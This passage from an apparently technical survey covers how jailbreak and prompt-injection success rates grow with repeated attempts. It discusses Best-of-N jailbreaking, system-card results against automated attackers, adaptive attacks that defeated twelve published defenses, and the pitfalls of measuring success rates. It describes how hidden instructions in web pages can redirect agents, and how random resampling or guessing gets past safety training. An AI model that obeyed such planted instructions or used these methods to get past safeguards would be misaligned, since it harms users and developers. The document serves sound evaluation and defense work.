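Even without a shift, the evaluation can miss the queries most likely to cause failures. Suppose one query in a million is a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the model's safety training, and each jailbreak works half the time. An evaluation of 1,000 queries has a 99.9% chance of containing no jailbreaks, in which case its ten highest scores provide no information about them. About ten jailbreaks can be expected among the first 10 million queries in deployment.

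Testing with attacks measures an attacker's success more directly, but only for the attacks the testers try. Wu and Hilton suggest instead estimating the failure probability under a distribution so wide that every possible input has some chance of appearing. But if an input consists of 20 tokens, each drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000, any particular input has a probability of about $10^{-94}$. To show that no bad input exists, a tester would need an upper bound on the failure probability below that value, whereas Wu and Hilton could check their estimates only down to $10^{-9}$.

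## Language-model defenses and attacks seen in deployment

Safety tests for language models usually start from a fixed list of harmful requests. The tester submits each one, and a judge (a person or another model) decides whether the attack succeeded. The share of successes is the attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that this name is misleading because the rate is usually the share of goals achieved, and a tester may make one attempt at each goal or several hundred.

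The number of attempts matters because the model samples each response at random. If $p(x)$ is again the probability that one attempt at request $x$ succeeds, the expected success rate after $n$ independent attempts at each request is

$$S(n)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[1-(1-p(x))^n\big].$$

With $n=1$, this averages over the requests and the model's random choices, so it is an average-case measure. As $n$ grows, it approaches the share of requests with any chance of success. Under ordinary random sampling, every possible response has positive probability, so that share is 100% for any model without a filter. The strict worst case is therefore as uninformative here as it was for Gaussian noise.

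Limiting an attacker to $n$ attempts is much like setting the tolerance $\rho$ in probabilistic robustness to about $1/n$, except that the threshold is gradual. With 100 attempts, a request that succeeds 0.1% of the time has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. That chance rises to 63% for a request that succeeds 1% of the time and 99% for one that succeeds 5% of the time.

Two models with the same average attack success rate can respond very differently to repeated attempts. Suppose one model complies with each harmful request 1% of the time, and another complies half the time with 2% of requests and never with the rest. A single attempt has an average success rate of 1% against either model. After 100 independent attempts at each request, an attacker would get an answer to about 63% of requests from the first model and 2% from the second. Someone who wants an answer to one particular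 request would usually prefer to attack the first model, while someone who would settle for any harmful answer needs to find only one request that the second model sometimes answers.

### Success by number of attempts

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, measured how success grows by submitting up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of each of 159 harmful requests. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate was 0.6% with a single unaltered request, 41% after 100 altered copies and 78% after 10,000. GPT-4o reached 89% after 10,000. Developers have replaced these models several times since, but the shape of the curve is still of interest. Hughes and colleagues fitted it with a power law,

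$$-\log S(n)=a\,n^{-b}.$$

The last two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet imply that $b$ is about 0.28, so ten times as many attempts divides $-\log S$ by about 1.9. The formula would then predict an 88% success rate after 100,000 attempts. In the text experiments, curves fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the success rate after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The predictions were consistently too low for models that ended with high success rates.

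This growth is much slower than it would be if all requests were equally vulnerable, because attacks succeed early on the easy requests and the remaining ones are far more resistant. With equal vulnerability, a 41% success rate after 100 attempts would rise to 99.5% after 1,000.

*Escaping Alignment* (2026) notes that averaging over individual success rates is a well-established source of power laws. If the success rate $p(x)$ has a density near zero proportional to $p^{b-1}$, the share of requests that have never succeeded after $n$ attempts falls roughly as $n^{-b}$. But the paper disputes that the measured curves follow a clean power law. Other researchers had reported that the remaining failures eventually disappear exponentially, and the paper suggests that this may only reflect the limited size of the test sets. Any finite test set has a most resistant request, and once the number of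 attempts is well beyond what that request needs, the few remaining failures disappear quickly. A larger test set might contain harder requests.

The formula for $S(n)$ also assumes that the attempts are independent. If a tester stores $M$ attempts at a request and $k$ of them succeed, the chance that a random selection of $n$ includes a success is

$$1-\binom{M-k}{n}\Big/\binom{M}{n}.$$

If 10 of 200 stored attempts succeeded, a random selection of ten includes at least one success 41% of the time. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) warns that this figure describes a real attacker only if the stored attempts differ from one another. If a model always gives the same answer to the same input, repeating the input adds no new test. The paper recommends reporting the number of distinct responses as a share of all attempts.

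### Prompt injection in recent system cards

Prompt injection is an attack on agents, which are models that read material such as web pages and email and take actions for a user. The attacker hides an instruction in the material and succeeds if the agent follows it. Some developers publish test results for these attacks in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. When VentureBeat compared documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, only Anthropic's showed how the attacker's chance of success grew with the number of attempts.

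The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate against an older model was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic replaced an earlier Gray Swan benchmark because its models were scoring at or near the maximum. The replacement, Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI), has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks from a contest, chosen because they worked well across different models. Anthropic reports its results for up to 15 attempts.

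| Model and benchmark | One attempt | Several attempts | If every attempt were equally likely to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, IPI | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5, IPI | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, IPI | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |

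The last column is a calculation from the single-attempt rate. The measured rates are lower, which again suggests that vulnerability is uneven.

Opus 5 had the lowest rate of any model in the comparison. The best model from another developer, Meta's Muse Spark, was at 16.5% after 15 attempts. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some, and that would favor the competitors. But all the attacks existed before the test, so the figures don't measure how well an attacker would do after studying Opus 5 in particular.

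Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that the smaller Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. Haiku 5.5 was less resistant than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on a separate Gray Swan benchmark.

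The Opus 5 card also covers Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves its attacks with experience. Shade made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Anthropic counted both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success, with and without probes, which are filters that inspect material before the model acts on it. These are the results for models with extended thinking turned on:

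| Model | Attempts | Scenarios | Attempts, with probes | Scenarios, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 0.41% | 11 of 40 |

About one attempt in 180 succeeded against Opus 5, yet the attacker succeeded at least once in a third of the scenarios. When probes were added to Mythos 5, the share of successful attempts fell slightly, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11. Chance could explain the increase, since a scenario in which attacks work about once in 200 attempts will often show no success in one run and one or two in the next. With probes, Sonnet 5 does better than Opus 5 on the share of successful attempts but worse on the number of scenarios with a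 success.

When the models operated a computer through its graphical interface, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 0.54% of attempts, nearly the same rate as in coding, but all the successes were in one of 14 scenarios. About 15 of the 200 attempts at that scenario succeeded, which gives an attacker a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts. In coding, the successful attacks were spread over 13 scenarios, a difference that an average over attempts does not show.

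In web browsing, an attacker given ten attempts per scenario succeeded against Opus 5 in 11 of 129 scenarios. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards, none of the 1,290 attempts succeeded. The scenarios were curated, so this result doesn't directly bound the risk in ordinary use. Even if they were a random sample of those an agent might face, up to about 2.3% of such scenarios could still be vulnerable to the same attack, by the rule of three from rare-event testing.

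Anthropic describes Shade's threat model as deliberately permissive. A real attacker usually doesn't know the exact deployment, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. In the coding test, though, Shade had practiced on earlier models before Anthropic applied it to the new ones. An attacker who could practice on Opus 5 itself might have done better.

### Twelve defenses under adaptive attack

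Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, show how much a fixed set of attacks can leave out. They retested 12 defenses against jailbreaks or prompt injection, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Those evaluations used either fixed lists of known attacks or general-purpose searches not adapted to the defense. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defense and put no tight limit on computation.

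| Defense | Approach | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompt wording | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt wording | above 95% |
| RPO | Prompt wording | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter | above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Filter | 71% |
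| Data Sentinel | Secret check | every case tested |
| MELON | Secret check | 95% |

The reported attack success rate against MetaSecAlign was 2%. When Nasr and colleagues ran a benchmark's fixed attacks on Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, the success rates were as low as 1%. These figures may be accurate averages over the attacks in those benchmarks, but they were very poor estimates of what an attacker could achieve by searching for new attacks.

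MELON depends partly on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. An attack that didn't use any knowledge of this check still succeeded 76% of the time, and knowing how the defense worked raised the success rate to 95%. MELON therefore seemed strong mostly because earlier attacks were weak, and secrecy added relatively little.

Hughes and colleagues had also attacked a model defended with Circuit Breakers, and succeeded on 52% of requests after 10,000 random variations of each. The adaptive attack reached 100% on the same benchmark. The two teams may have used different requests and judging rules, but the gap fits the expectation that search succeeds more often than random sampling.

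In a contest that Nasr and colleagues ran with more than 500 participants, people did even better than the automated search. On a subset of scenarios, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded in every scenario. A scenario counted as broken if any participant broke it, so the 100% is a worst case over a large group of people, and a single participant's success rate could have been much lower. The 100% is still the relevant figure for a public system if the people who find attacks share them.

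Nasr and colleagues did not design their retest of the 12 defenses to measure how much effort each one takes to break, so a defense that makes an attacker spend a day on a problem instead of a minute gets no credit for the extra time. They reject the idea that a few days of computing time amounts to real security, but they accept that filters can stop some unsophisticated attacks. They also caution against ranking the defenses by these results, because the tests used different benchmarks.

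These results don't rule out training as a defense. Training on a fixed set of attacks failed in these tests, as it had for image classifiers, but adversarial training made image classifiers more robust to the kinds of attack it searched for.

### When success rates are comparable

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, a success rate can be compared with another only if it has a rule for what counts as success, a distribution of goals, and a statement of what the attacker can do, including how many attempts count toward each goal. Two rates are comparable if they estimate quantities worth comparing and both tests measure those quantities accurately.

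One of their examples is a comparison by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, in which one jailbreaking method succeeded on 89% of requests and another on 31%. The first method was scored on the most promising of 392 responses to each request, and the second on a single response. A request that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392. The figures therefore don't show which method is better.

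Chouldechova and colleagues also tested simple repetition by sending 160 unmodified requests from a published study to Llama 2 7B, which had scored as one of the safest models in that study. They sampled 50 responses to each request at a high randomness setting, and for 83% of requests at least one response was judged harmful. The best of 17 jailbreaking methods in the original study had reached 88%, and most had stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison isn't exact, but any new method evaluated over many attempts should at least beat simple repetition.

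Errors by the judge can also create a difference between equally safe models. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, the expected measured rate for a single attempt is

$$\alpha\,\mathrm{TPR}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{FPR},$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes and FPR is the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. Suppose two models both have $\alpha=50\%$ and the judge is 80% accurate on each. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, the measured rate is 60%. With 76% and 16%, it is 46%.

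Repeated attempts make false positives more serious. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses would report a success within 100 attempts for 63% of requests, even if the model never produced a harmful response. Hughes and colleagues therefore checked flagged responses by hand, but the search had already stopped at some false positives, so they could not tell whether later attempts would have succeeded. This made the success rate seem to level off for some models.

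The requests themselves may be poor measures of harm. In the study that supplied the 160 requests, ten were meant to violate OpenAI's policy on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying would clearly violate the policy in one case, would be borderline in seven and would clearly be allowed in two.

The same problems affect results from 2026. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 with GPT-Red, a model that it trained to generate attacks. This amounts to testing against a distribution of attacks, and the result is an average over that distribution. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports success rates for attacks hidden in other material, which can be set beside the IPI results in Anthropic's card:

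| Version of GPT-5.6 | GPT-Red, average per attack | IPI, within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

Luna is the most resistant version in one test and the least resistant in the other. The tests used different attacks, environments and numbers of attempts, and OpenAI updated its results in August, after Anthropic published its card. Both rankings could be correct, each for the distribution its test used. Neither test shows which version would best resist an attacker who chose the most effective attack for each.

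Comparisons over time can be just as difficult. VentureBeat reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding test with 200 attempts, whereas Shade succeeded in 23 of 40 coding scenarios against the later Opus 4.8. These two results alone don't show whether the later model was weaker or the test had become harder.

### What real attackers do

All of these tests include an attacker by design. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms from deployed systems, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient calculations.

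An incident gets into such a database only if someone notices it, works out the cause and makes it public. If each incident had a 1% chance of being reported this way, there would still be a 5% chance of finding no reports after 300 incidents. Finding no reports is therefore good evidence against very frequent attacks of this kind, but weak evidence against occasional ones.

Apruzzese and colleagues also obtained data from a detector that a security company used to find phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages and passed them to human experts. Most were unlike anything in the training data. The team released 100 pages it classed as evasive alongside *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023). The techniques in the pages it examined had been known for decades.

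These attackers built whole pages, so they did not have to start from a random page and stay within a pointwise budget. The result resembled a shift in the population of inputs to the detector. But the sample contains only pages near the decision boundary. The experts would never have seen a page optimized well enough for the detector to pass it with high confidence, so the study probably missed the most successful attacks.

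A description of Facebook's spam detection shows why an attacker's access to a model matters. An attacker has to get past several layers. The early layers block large-scale attacks, including attempts to learn about the system by sending many queries. Few events reach the deep-learning model in the last layer, and the final decision is delayed, so an attacker can't easily make 10,000 attempts and learn from each one. But the attacks that do reach the model are those the other layers failed to stop, so its error rate on a random sample of spam may not predict how well it handles them.

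The last case is a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers usually measure the effort of an attack by counting queries, which leaves out the time people spend thinking. Contestants also had a reason to save queries, which a criminal with no query limit might not have.

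Practitioners' views seem consistent with these cases. Apruzzese and colleagues trace their work to a 2022 seminar that opened with a survey of machine-learning practitioners by Grosse and colleagues. Practitioners apparently did not find most of the attacks in the research literature worrying, and several people from industry remarked that "real attackers guess." *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) is a later practitioner study on the same subject. Such surveys help show what defenders worry about, but like the incident database, they omit attacks that went unnoticed, so they are incomplete evidence of how often attacks happen.

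Companies' threat reports are selective too. An account that makes 500 failed attempts is easier to notice than one that succeeds on its second try, so the attackers in a report may be more persistent and less skilled than those the company missed. A small phishing campaign can also go undetected because it provides too few examples for an automated system to learn from.

Public lists can also overstate the danger. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks, most of them from a catalog kept by MITRE, a research organization. Some were demonstrations by academics, including on production systems, rather than malicious attacks. Others would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted. Such cases prove that an attack is possible, but they shouldn't be used to estimate how often it happens.

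### Does rarity justify an average?

If sophisticated attacks are rare, a defender might reasonably prefer a system that works better on ordinary inputs. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a version of this argument for network intrusion detection systems. Attackers can't see the model's gradients, outsiders aren't supposed to be able to query it, and the features of network traffic constrain one another. The paper concludes that most defenses against gradient-based attacks have large drawbacks and little benefit in this setting.

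That is a reasonable argument against adding protection from one *method* of attack, but it doesn't show that attackers are rare or that they pick inputs at random. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker without gradients could still try random changes and keep the ones that work best. This search is less efficient than one that uses gradients.

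For language models, it is even less reassuring that an attacker does not calculate gradients. Nasr and colleagues found gradient-based attacks unreliable against these models, while human attackers with limited feedback succeeded in every scenario tested, so guessing may be the stronger method.

Apruzzese and colleagues argue on economic grounds that attackers choose the cheapest method that meets their goal and that defenders should give priority to the most likely threats. They see value in defenses that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, since those attackers are more common. This is sensible advice for a defender with a small budget, but the same reasoning implies that the mix of attacks depends on the defense.

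Suppose a successful attack is worth $50. For each target, guesswork costs $1 and works 30% of the time, while an optimized attack costs $35 and works 90% of the time. Guesswork earns an average of $14 and the optimized attack $10, so attackers guess, and the defender's records contain no optimized attacks. If the defender then blocks enough guesses that only 5% succeed, guesswork earns only $1.50, and attackers switch to the optimized attack, which the defender had no reason to expect from past data. The defense still helped, since it cut the attackers' average profit from $14 to $10, but the old attack frequencies no longer apply.

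Like a measured attack prevalence $\pi$, the field studies describe attacks on the defenses that existed at the time. To apply them to a new defense, one has to ask which remaining attack would be easiest and whether it would still be worth carrying out.

A small number of attackers can also produce a large number of attacked inputs. Anthropic notes that one malicious instruction on a public web page can affect any agent that reads it, without the attacker targeting anyone. If 50,000 agents read the page and each follows the instruction with probability 0.2%, the expected number of compromised agents is 100. This calculation requires the average rate for the specific instruction that the attacker posted. The 0.2% for Opus 5 is an average over 1,130 attacks, and an attacker who can test them beforehand would post the one that works best.
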